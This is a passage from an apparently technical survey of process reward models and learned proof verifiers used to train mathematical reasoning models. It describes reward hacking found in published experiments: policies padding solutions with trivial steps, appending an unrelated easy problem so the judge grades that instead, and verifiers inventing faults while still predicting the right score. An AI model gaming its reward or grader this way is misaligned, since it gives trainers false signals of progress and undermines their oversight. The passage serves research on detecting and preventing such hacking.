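Turning these estimates into yes-or-no labels adds noise. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, sampled eight completions per step and labelled the step correct if any of them succeeded. Under this rule, if the completing model recovers from a wrong step one time in ten, that step still has a 57% chance of being labelled correct. Stricter thresholds gave worse PRMs, presumably because they mislabel more correct steps on hard problems.

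To compare the labels, Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model and tested them on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reach a correct answer but contain a wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd, an existing dataset with completion-based labels, found the wrong step in 3.8% of solutions, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

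The ranking changed when each PRM was used to pick one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted. A PRM trained on the team's own completion-based labels picked a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. This would be expected if the first PRM estimates $v_t$ and the second estimates $c_t$, but the gap is small, and neither PRM beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). Several published PRMs seem to base their scores mainly on the final answer, since they gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

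### From step labels to DeepSeek-R1

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using grade-school mathematics. The two methods produced similar numbers of correct answers, but getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps, covering 12,000 problems. Their process reward model was better than an outcome reward model at picking correct solutions from a large sample.

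Math-Shepherd then replaced human labels with estimates of each step's chance of success, computed from sampled completions, and many later PRMs used the same method. Step labels became much cheaper, but the score now measured $v_t$ instead of $c_t$.

Most of this work used PRMs to choose among finished solutions. Training a policy on their scores proved harder, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek listed PRMs among the unsuccessful attempts in its report on the reasoning model R1. DeepSeek gave three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, a learned PRM leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computation and complicates training. DeepSeek still thought PRMs were useful for ranking finished answers, but thought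 the benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

### Combining the scores

Reinforcement learning often needs one number for a whole solution. Suppose the third step of a four-step solution is wrong, and a PRM scores the steps 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90. The table shows the reward under five rules for combining these scores, and how it changes if the policy adds six trivial steps, each scoring 0.95, or deletes the second step. This assumes that the trivial steps come before the last one and the other scores stay the same.

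| Rule | Four steps | Six trivial steps added | Second step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Product | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Geometric mean | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Mean | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The last score does not reflect the error, and both averages reward padding. The product rewards the policy for leaving out any step that scores below 1, even one the argument needs. It also penalizes length, so a flawless 30-step solution with 0.98 for every step gets only 0.55.

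If a solution's reward is its lowest step score, padding the solution or deleting steps doesn't change the reward, unless the policy deletes the worst step. But the minimum gives the same reward to a solution with one wrong step as to one with five equally bad steps. A single false alarm can also lower the reward of a correct solution. If a PRM wrongly rejects each correct step with an independent 2% probability, it will reject at least one step in 45% of flawless 30-step solutions.

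Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, tested four of these rules, all except the mean, on identical step scores. For each problem, Zheng used a PRM's scores to select the best solution from a pool of 32. Zheng then deleted one step from a solution, rescored it, put the edited version into the pool and checked whether the selection changed. Across seven scoring models and two problem sets, the selection changed more often with the product than with any other rule, by an average of 9.6 percentage points over the geometric mean, 10.1 over the minimum and 12.7 over the last score.

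These figures measure the stability of the choice and are weak evidence of its accuracy. With a Qwen PRM, the product and the geometric mean selected different solutions for 216 of 500 MATH problems, but had 372 and 369 correct answers respectively. The experiment also tested only selection. The effect could be larger in training, where a policy has many chances to learn to leave out steps for a higher reward.

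The right rule also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. Multiplying scores that estimate $v_t$ makes no sense, because they all refer to the same future event. A solution whose estimated chance of success rises from 0.60 to 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95 has a product of 0.32, even though it is very likely right by the end. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on completions, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on judgments of individual steps.

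### Credit for individual steps

When all steps share one reward, the rule for combining their scores still determines which improvements raise it. If the reward is the last score, only improving the final step helps, and if it is the minimum, only improving the lowest-scoring step does. With the mean, raising any of the four scores by 0.2 adds 0.05 to the reward. With the product, doubling the third score to 0.40 doubles the reward, while raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 increases it by about 6%.

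Alternatively, each step can have its own credit. The usual method, which *DeepSeekMath* applied to normalized scores, adds a step's score to the scores of all later steps. If the scores in the example are rescaled to a range of −1 to 1, they become 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.8, and the credits are 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. The wrong third step still gets positive credit because the fourth step's score more than offsets its negative one. Adding high-scoring steps later in the solution raises the credit of every step before them.

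Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replaced the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score, and later steps get zero. In the example, the credits are −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. They implement this by weighting the scores before adding them up:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i.$$

At $T = 0.1$, the paper's setting, nearly all the weight in the example falls on the third step. The two correct steps before it are also penalized, on the grounds that they led to the error. If the same two steps also open successful rollouts, they get better credit there, which should partly offset the penalty.

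In their experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the run that used the sum collapsed after 25 training steps, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The PRM gave its highest scores to steps that planned the solution, and the sum reinforced these so strongly that the policy learned to plan without solving the problem. With the minimum and the same PRM, accuracy rose to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on final answers, though both figures come from the best checkpoint of each run. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the policy eventually exploited it even with the minimum.

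When scores estimate $v_t$, a step's credit can be the change in the chance of success, as Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024. If the original four scores estimated $v_t$, the changes after the first step would be −0.05, −0.70 and +0.70. These changes add up to the last score minus the first, and trivial steps that leave the chance of success unchanged get no credit. But the method also doesn't penalize a wrong step that leaves the chance unchanged, such as cancelling the sixes.

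### ScalePRM

DeepSeek had objected to the quality and cost of step labels as well as to reward hacking. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained generative PRMs without human labels or known answers. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each solution 16 times, step by step, without seeing the correct answer.

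The majority verdict on each step became that step's label. From the 16 written checks, the researchers randomly picked one that agreed with the majority on every step. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the resulting set of about 63,000 examples to write such checks. They trained three versions of the judge: an outcome judge that gives only a final yes or no, a plain PRM that first gives a verdict on each step, and an explaining PRM that also writes a reason before each verdict.

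They evaluated the two PRMs on ProcessBench, where a judge has to locate the first wrong step or declare the solution correct. The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. A judge that accepts every solution scores 0 because its accuracy on faulty solutions is 0.

The plain PRM scored 67.5. Training on a single check per solution gave 63.9, and showing the checking model the correct answer gave 66.4. Rahman and colleagues attribute the last result to the checking model's tendency, when shown the answer, to accept flawed steps if the solution ended correctly and reject sound ones if it didn't. They also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. The majority verdicts matched their labels on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for single checks.

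So in this set-up, repeated checking replaced the answer key without loss of performance. However, Zhang and colleagues had already released a PRM half the size that scored higher, at 73.5. *ScalePRM* omits that model from its comparison. Zhang and colleagues used known answers, and kept only training examples where completion-based labels and a language model's verdicts put the error in the same place.

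For reinforcement learning, Rahman and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-Math-7B to write solutions in marked steps. They then trained it with GRPO on 17,000 problems, using 16 rollouts per problem. The reward was the judge's final yes-or-no verdict, and a response that broke the required format scored 0. For comparison, they trained the same policy with an exact checker that matched final answers. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, both for the policy's single most likely answer and over 16 sampled answers per problem.

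| Reward | Most likely answer (%) | 16 samples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5 | 34.6 |
| Exact answer checker | 43.9 | 41.4 |
| Plain PRM | 44.1 | 40.3 |
| Explaining PRM | 47.4 | 45.2 |

The paper's headline result is the 47.4% in the first column. Two of the six benchmarks are editions of the AIME, an American competition with 30 problems a year, so solving one more problem raises the score on either by 3.3 points. The average over 16 samples is less affected by chance. By that measure, the explaining PRM still led the exact checker by almost four points, but the plain PRM fell slightly behind the checker. A control run with random rewards did not improve accuracy, so the gains were not a side effect of training on arbitrary scores.

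One possible reason the learned judge trained the policy better than the correct answer did is that the judge can reject a correct answer reached by luck through bad reasoning. Another is that the judge has twice as many parameters as the policy and learned from an even larger model, so it may transfer some of both models' ability to the policy. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

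Writing explanations seems to have mattered more than judging steps. On the three benchmarks used to compare all three judges, policies averaged 33.5% when trained with the outcome judge, 34.0% with the plain PRM, and 41.1% with the explaining PRM. Finer credit assignment does not explain the gain, because the final verdict gave every token of a rollout the same advantage. The explaining PRM scored lower than the plain one on ProcessBench, at 65.7, so a judge's score there is a poor guide to its value in training.

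Rahman and colleagues also tried three rewards that used the step verdicts directly. One mixed the share of correct steps into the reward of a correctly formatted response,

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where $k$ of the $n$ steps pass and $y$ is the final verdict, 1 or 0. A second, selective advantage, kept the advantage of a step only if the verdict on it agreed with the advantage. Correct steps in failed rollouts and wrong steps in successful ones then had no effect, whereas the FSPO method of Li and Ng would have reversed their advantages. The third, taken from earlier work, gave each step a reward of $+1/n$ or $-1/n$ and combined this with the final verdict. On the same three benchmarks, selective advantage reached 44.0%. The third method reached 41.2%, about the same as the final verdict alone, and the mixed reward did worst.

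The mixed reward did badly because the policy learned to inflate the number of steps. It split simple operations, such as an addition, into several smaller ones that were almost sure to pass. One problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later. If 3 of 4 steps pass, adding six trivial steps that also pass raises the share of correct steps from 0.75 to 0.90 and the reward by 0.06. This gain is small, but when all rollouts have the same final verdict, their rewards differ only in the share of correct steps, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes that difference count as much as a difference in correctness.

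Selective advantage also led the policy to inflate the number of steps when there was no penalty on it. The judge evaluated very long solutions poorly and marked few of their steps wrong, so the selection no longer filtered out much. The third method divides the reward for each step by the number of steps, so the policy took the opposite shortcut and merged its whole solution into one step, which received the full reward.

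In the most damaging shortcut, the policy learned to attempt the question and then append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. The judge graded the appended problem instead and gave full marks. With both PRMs, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the benchmarks dropped to almost zero. With the outcome judge, this collapse came at about step 400. The researchers stopped it by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it, a rule that a program can check without relying on the learned judge.

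### Benchmarks for finding errors

ProcessBench tests whether a judge can find the first error in a solution. Later steps aren't scored, because a valid deduction from a wrong number is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The solutions come from twelve open models released in 2024. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if at least three experts agreed on the position of the error. This rule excluded about 30% of the solutions, so the hardest cases are probably missing.

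PRMBench (2025) has a label for every step. Its developers took correct solutions from PRM800K and had a language model insert errors. *GPRM* (2026) lists PRMBench's three dimensions as simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. Simplicity covers redundant and circular steps, soundness covers false or contradictory ones, and sensitivity covers missing conditions and misleading details. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) explains that the final score averages an F1 for faulty solutions and an F1 for correct ones. The paper excludes PRMs trained on PRM800K from its comparison because they may have seen the original solutions. The same concern applies to Cheng and colleagues' PRM, which was trained on PRM800K and ranked third among open PRMs on PRMBench.

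Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* as a test closer to current training, where the judge has to assess a strong policy. They gave 80 recent Olympiad problems, most of them open-ended, to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts graded all 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. A step fails if it is wrong, depends on an earlier error or lacks sufficient justification. The table compares results on finding the first error, a task that Hard2Verify shares with ProcessBench.

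| Judge | Type | ProcessBench F1 | Hard2Verify F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 31.5 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM | 56.5 | – |
| ScalePRM, plain, 14B | Generative PRM | 67.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted model | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| o1-mini | Prompted model | 87.9 | – |
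| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted model | – | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | Prompted model | – | 69.7 |

PRMs had improved considerably on ProcessBench by early 2025, but o1-mini, a general reasoning model, already scored higher with only a prompt. Progress on the benchmark has been modest since. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall result in its comparison, although the paper's own method was 4.2% better on MATH problems.

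Much of the work in 2026 is on better training signals. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), a PRM trained on completion-based labels averaged only 27.7 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on the paper's alternative labels scored higher on all four problem sets, and its PRMBench score was 22% higher in relative terms. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports gains of 8 to 14 points on ProcessBench over a prompted language model. The method in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) made a PRM accept fewer wrong steps on PRMBench but reject slightly more correct ones, and raised the overall score only modestly.

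The drop from 78.3 to 37.3 for the largest Qwen PRM shows that a good ProcessBench score guarantees little on harder material. Pandit and colleagues overstate the failure when they describe such PRMs as worse than random guessing on this task. They define guessing as 50% accuracy on both faulty and correct solutions, but random guessing would locate an error among nine or so steps less than half the time.

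The weaker prompted models failed by accepting almost everything. Even Seed-OSS-36B, one of the stronger open models, approved a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input. A judge that misses such gaps gives similar rewards to complete and incomplete proofs, so training on its verdicts can hardly teach a policy to close the gaps.

More computation helped when the judge used it to think for longer. When Pandit and colleagues moved gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting, its F1 for labelling every step rose from 61.5 to 74.6. Majority votes over up to 16 short checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B barely helped, although such votes had clearly improved the labels in *ScalePRM*. Voting can only remove errors that differ between checks, and a model that thinks too briefly about an Olympiad proof probably misses the same gap every time.

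## Grading whole proofs and checking the grader

A proof can't be graded by matching its final answer, because the problem states the conclusion in advance and a worthless proof can end with the same sentence as a correct one. Scoring each step separately can also miss what is wrong with a proof. Suppose a model is asked to prove that $n^3 - n$ is divisible by 3 for every integer $n$. It factors the expression as $(n-1)\,n\,(n+1)$, notes that 3 divides $n-1$ when $n$ leaves remainder 1 and $n+1$ when $n$ leaves remainder 2, and concludes that the claim holds for all $n$. Every calculation is right, but the proof omits the case where $n$ is a multiple of 3. Because the missing case isn't in any of the steps a PRM scores, the PRM could mark down the conclusion only if it kept track of which cases the earlier steps had covered.

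Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often accept obviously flawed proofs when asked to check them. Their system, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a learned judge to grade complete proofs written in ordinary mathematical English and a second judge to check the grading.

### A verifier and its loophole

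The proof judge, which Shao and colleagues call the verifier, reads a problem and a proof but is not given a reference solution. It writes an analysis of any faults it finds, then scores the proof. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. A proof that cites a published result must also prove that result to score 1.

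To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematicians scored a sample of them on the three-level scale. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to predict those scores. If the experts gave a proof the score $s$ and the verifier predicts $s'$, its reward is

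$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

provided that the output follows the required format. An exact match earns 1, a miss by one level earns 0.5, and confusing a perfect proof with a worthless one earns 0.

This formula makes the middle score a safe choice when the correct score is uncertain. If a proof's correct score has a 40% chance of being 0, a 20% chance of being 0.5 and a 40% chance of being 1, predicting 0.5 earns an average reward of 0.6, while predicting 0 or 1 earns 0.5.

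A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't assess the verifier's analysis. Suppose the experts gave the proof about $n^3 - n$ a score of 0.5 because of the missing case. A verifier that also predicts 0.5 would still earn the full reward if it overlooked the missing case and objected to the correct factorization. Shao and colleagues themselves noted that a verifier can earn the full reward on any flawed proof by predicting the right score and inventing faults.

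The verifier should identify a proof's real faults, even though the policy's reward depends only on the score. A verifier that gives the right score without finding the fault must be relying on something else, such as the proof's style, which a policy can change without improving its mathematics. DeepSeekMath-V2 also revises its proofs in response to the written analyses, so an invented fault can lead it to rewrite a correct passage.

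### The meta-verifier

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a meta-verifier, a judge that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then rates the analysis on whether the faults it reports exist and justify its score. The rating is 0 if all the reported faults are invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all the faults are real, the rating is 1, or 0.5 if the analysis misdescribes something or its score does not fit the faults. Mathematicians rated a set of the verifier's analyses on this scale, and the meta-verifier learned to predict their ratings in the same way that the verifier had learned to predict proof scores.

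The team then continued training the verifier with a reward that multiplies the parts:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Because the parts of the reward are multiplied, doing well on one part cannot make up for failing another. The verifier that gave the correct score of 0.5 but flagged only the factorization now receives a reward of $1 \times 1 \times 0 = 0$. If it had also flagged the missing case, it would receive 0.5.

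On proofs held out from training, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. The verifier had been trained to raise the meta-verifier's ratings, so the figure is a proxy reward and not an independent measurement. The increase shows that training optimized this reward, but new expert ratings would be needed to show that the verifier reports correspondingly fewer nonexistent faults.

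The meta-verifier is also designed to penalize invented faults but not missed ones. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports no faults, even if the proof contains obvious errors. This does little harm in the verifier's own training, because $R_{\text{score}}$ compares the verifier's score with the experts' and penalizes full marks for a faulty proof. It matters more when the policy grades itself, because no expert score is available.

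### Training the policy to grade its own proofs

The simplest way to train a policy with this verifier is to use the score as the reward. Shao and colleagues found a limitation in models that have to write a proof and assess it in the same response. Such a model tends to declare its proof correct even when the separate verifier easily finds flaws. They therefore required the policy to write a proof, then an analysis of the proof, then a score for it, and rewarded both parts:

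$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_{\text{score}}(s', s)\, R_{\text{meta}}\big).$$

Here $R_Y = s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's score for its own proof, and $R_{\text{meta}}$ is the rating of the policy's analysis. The table covers six cases, assuming the response has the right format and the meta-verifier follows its instructions.

| Verifier's score | Policy's own score | Policy's analysis | Reward |
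|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Reports no faults | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Invents a fault | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Describes the real faults | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Reports no faults | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | Describes the real faults | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | Reports no faults | 0 + 0 = 0 |

A policy that cannot solve a problem and writes a worthless proof still earns a reward of 0.24 by accurately describing what is wrong with it. A slightly flawed proof that the policy wrongly presents as perfect earns 0.50, so the policy has no reason to write bad proofs just to criticize them accurately. The policy earns the most by finding and fixing the faults before it finishes the response.

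Shao and colleagues trained the system with GRPO, which can give the smaller self-assessment term more influence than its weight suggests. If all eight rollouts on a hard problem contain worthless proofs and only one includes a self-assessment that admits this, GRPO's normalization gives that rollout the same advantage as a single correct proof among seven equal failures. Most of the training signal on problems beyond the policy's ability therefore comes from the self-assessment term.

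The formula compares the policy's self-assessment with the verifier's score rather than with the proof's actual correctness. Suppose the policy finds a real gap in its proof that the verifier has missed. It earns 0.76 if it reports the gap and scores the proof 0, but 1.00 if it reports no faults and scores the proof 1. The meta-verifier won't correct this, because it accepts any analysis that reports no faults. The policy is therefore rewarded for predicting the verifier's score even when that score is wrong, so its self-assessment is only as reliable as the verifier.

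Shao and colleagues repeated the process several times, training the verifier first and then starting the policy from the verifier's weights. As the policy's proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, and the verifier needed new labelled examples. In the last two rounds, automatic labels from repeated verification and meta-verification replaced human labels.

### What the experts graded

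The paper's results come from two kinds of grader. The difference matters because a policy trained on a verifier's scores has an advantage whenever the same verifier grades the test.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | Human experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Human experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
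| Putnam 2024 | Human experts | 118 points out of 120 |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Human experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, "competitive" on the advanced half |
| 91 in-house problems | System's own verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
| IMO Shortlist 2024, 31 problems | System's own verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

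The two Olympiad results are at gold-medal level. The best human score on the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, was 90. On IMO-ProofBench, DeepSeek's experts graded only their own system's proofs. The other systems' results came from the benchmark's developers, so the comparison mixes two sets of graders.

The comparison on the 91 in-house problems is much weaker evidence, because the verifier set each score by majority vote over eight of its analyses, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to satisfy that verifier. Its lead may reflect better proofs or proofs that suit this verifier, and the result alone does not show which. The same applies to the gains from revision on the Shortlist problems, where the model could revise each attempt up to seven times.

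The competition results required far more computation than a single attempt. For each problem, the system wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof. It kept the 64 highest-scoring proofs and revised them using analyses that reported faults. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 analyses, up to a limit of 16 times. The experts then marked the proof with the highest score.

This procedure also gives a small test of the verifier outside training. Shao and colleagues report that the problems experts marked as fully solved had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and that on the others the system usually identified the real faults in its own proof. This is good evidence that heavy use of the verifier can find correct proofs of very hard problems, but it covers only 24 competition problems. It is weaker evidence that a single verdict, of the kind used as the training reward, is reliable.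 Shao and colleagues do not compare policies trained with and without the meta-verifier, so the results cannot show how much it contributed.

### A small judge with a marking scheme

DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters and needed expert labels at several stages. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, trained a prover with only 4 billion parameters, using a judge that anyone can download. They replaced the verifier's general three-level scale with a separate marking scheme for each problem, much like those human examiners use.

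The team collected about 5,000 Olympiad-style problems, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point grading scheme for each. A scheme lists the partial results that earn points, claims that earn nothing, and deductions. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it is periodic, and limits certain incomplete solutions to 5 points. For the proof about $n^3 - n$, a scheme could set aside points for the multiples of 3, so that the judge would not have to find the missing case without help. The judge's instructions also allow for valid proofs that take a different route, by matching their steps to checkpoints that serve the same logical purpose.

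Qu and colleagues chose the judge to suit GRPO. They took the judge's score for each proof and subtracted its average score for proofs of the same problem, did the same with a trusted grader's scores, and compared the results. This measure doesn't penalize a judge that gives every proof one point too many, an error that would also do no harm in GRPO. On 438 human-graded solutions, the average error of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, fell from 1.43 to 1.21 points when they prompted it to follow the marking scheme strictly.

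On solutions to the team's own training problems, a larger judge was barely more accurate. Measured against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, the average error was 1.19 for GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning setting and 1.16 for GPT-OSS-120B, which has six times as many parameters. The team chose the smaller model for its speed. Giving the judge a reference proof as well as the scheme slightly increased the error, presumably because the scheme already contained what the judge needed. An average error of more than one point out of seven is still large enough that the judge will often rank two similar proofs in the wrong order.

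The policy first learned from about 7,500 proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2 and then trained with GRPO on the judge's scores, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The table shows the effect of each stage separately. Gemini 3 Pro graded the first two benchmarks, while the third has final answers that can be checked.

| Model | IMO-ProofBench (%) | ProofBench (%) | IMO-AnswerBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
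| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After supervised training | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, the judge | 38.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of the improvement came from imitating DeepSeekMath-V2. Training on the judge's scores added only half a point there, but 11.6 points on ProofBench. The gain of 10 points on IMO-AnswerBench is perhaps the most convincing, because the policy had not trained on questions that ask only for an answer, and it could not improve on them by writing proofs that a language model scores highly. After training, the policy also scored higher than its own judge on all three benchmarks. Evidently, a judge with a good marking scheme can train a policy to write better proofs than its own, although this policy had also learned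 from a much larger model.

When the trained model could combine and revise many attempts, it scored 56.9% on IMO-ProofBench, close to DeepSeekMath-V2's result in the table, but it used about 22 times as many tokens as a single attempt.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes and also graded the proof benchmarks, so its biases could have affected both training and evaluation. To check, an experienced human evaluator on the team read a sample of the proofs. The evaluator agreed with Gemini 3 Pro's grades on most problems, thought they were occasionally a little generous, and saw no clear sign of reward hacking. The one large disagreement was over a long calculation for a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, which the evaluator rejected because it had an algebraic error and too many gaps. Other models had produced similar calculations, so the policy probably hadn't learned this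 approach just to increase its reward.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

DeepSeek's loophole also exists in judges that compare two responses and pick the better one. Such a judge has only two possible answers, so it is right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares this task with ordinary mathematics problems. On 500 problems from MATH, models hardly ever reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. On HelpSteer3, a set of paired responses with human preferences and written reviews, they often picked the right response and gave a flawed critique. The paper attributes the difference to the much larger number of possible answers in mathematics. (Wrong steps were much more common in ProcessBench's correct MATH solutions, but those came from 2024 models and the standard was stricter.)

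The paper grades a critique by having Gemini 2.5 Pro measure its similarity to the human-written one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test and also examines what happens to policies trained on the judges. Each pair of responses has a reference explanation of why one is better. On HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro produces this explanation by merging three human reviews. On RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, it is told only which response is better and writes the reasons itself. Gemini 3 Pro then identifies the decisive points in the reference explanation and checks whether the judge's explanation names them. If the reference points to a calculation error and the judge objects to the tone, the judge's explanation fails, even if the judge chose the right response.

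This test is stricter than DeepSeek's meta-verification in that it can catch a fault the judge failed to mention, because the reference explanation lists it. But it needs a reference explanation, and it may reject a judge that gives a different but equally good reason for its choice.

Lai and colleagues derive two measures from the test. Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts with a failed explanation, and the fidelity score is the share of all cases in which both the verdict and the explanation are right:

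$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness}).$$

On HelpSteer3, a published judge, RRM-32B, chose the right response in 74.7% of cases but gave the wrong reasons for 59.0% of those choices, so its fidelity score was only 30.6%. Qwen3-14B, a general model not specially trained as a judge, had almost the same accuracy (74.1%) but a higher fidelity score (44.5%). Lai and colleagues used each judge to train a copy of Qwen3-8B on general user prompts. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on a range of benchmarks while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

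They then trained their own judges in two ways. One group earned a reward for every correct verdict. The other, the R-Align group, earned it only if the explanation also passed a check by GPT-OSS-120B, which stood in for the more expensive Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the judges' results on HelpSteer3 and the average score on eight benchmarks of the policies trained with them. The policy scored 53.9 before this training.

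| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Spurious correctness (%) | Fidelity (%) | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 72.9 | 45.8 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, rewarded for verdicts | 72.9 | 44.6 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 34.6 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 74.1 | 40.0 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| 14B, rewarded for verdicts | 75.5 | 46.9 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 29.2 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

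Rewarding the larger judge only for its verdicts made it slightly more accurate but made its reasons worse. The R-Align judges gave better reasons at both sizes, and policies trained with them scored on average 2.1 and 2.3 points higher than policies trained with judges rewarded only for verdicts. With the 8B judges, the R-Align policy did worse on two of the eight benchmarks, and about two thirds of the total gain came from WildBench and Arena-Hard, where language models grade open-ended answers. Those graders may share some of the training judge's preferences.

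Lai and colleagues also calculated how well each measure predicts the quality of the trained policy. Across the three judge benchmarks, the correlation with the policy average was 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy and 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity. These figures appear to cover only seven judges, the six in the table and RRM-32B. The low values for accuracy depend heavily on RRM-32B, which had good accuracy but produced a very poor policy. Without it, the published results for the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor on every benchmark, but by a much smaller margin, and six related judges are too few to estimate that margin well.

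The fidelity measure depends on a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided which judges' explanations matched them. Gemini 3 Pro also had the lowest spurious correctness of all the models tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%, probably in part because it was agreeing with itself. Human annotators checked 53 of its decisions, all on explanations from Qwen3-14B, and its F1 against their decisions was 0.90. This supports using it to compare judges like Qwen3-14B, but the check didn't cover its decisions on its own explanations, which are the most likely to be biased.

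## Scoring consistency

A consistency score requires only pieces of text to compare, and the policy can often generate all of them, whereas judging proofs and factual claims requires marking schemes, retrieved evidence or expert labels. This makes consistency an easy reward to obtain for questions with no stored answer, but a policy's outputs can be consistent and still wrong. Papers use "consistency" for four different comparisons.

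| What should agree | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Statements within one response | The first paragraph describes a drug as safe in pregnancy, and the last warns pregnant patients not to take it |
| The reasoning and the final answer | The working arrives at 68.4 grams, and the answer line gives 0 |
| Several answers to the same question | Five attempts at a problem give one result, and three give another |
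| Turns of a conversation | A simulated patient who avoids crowds looks forward to a party |

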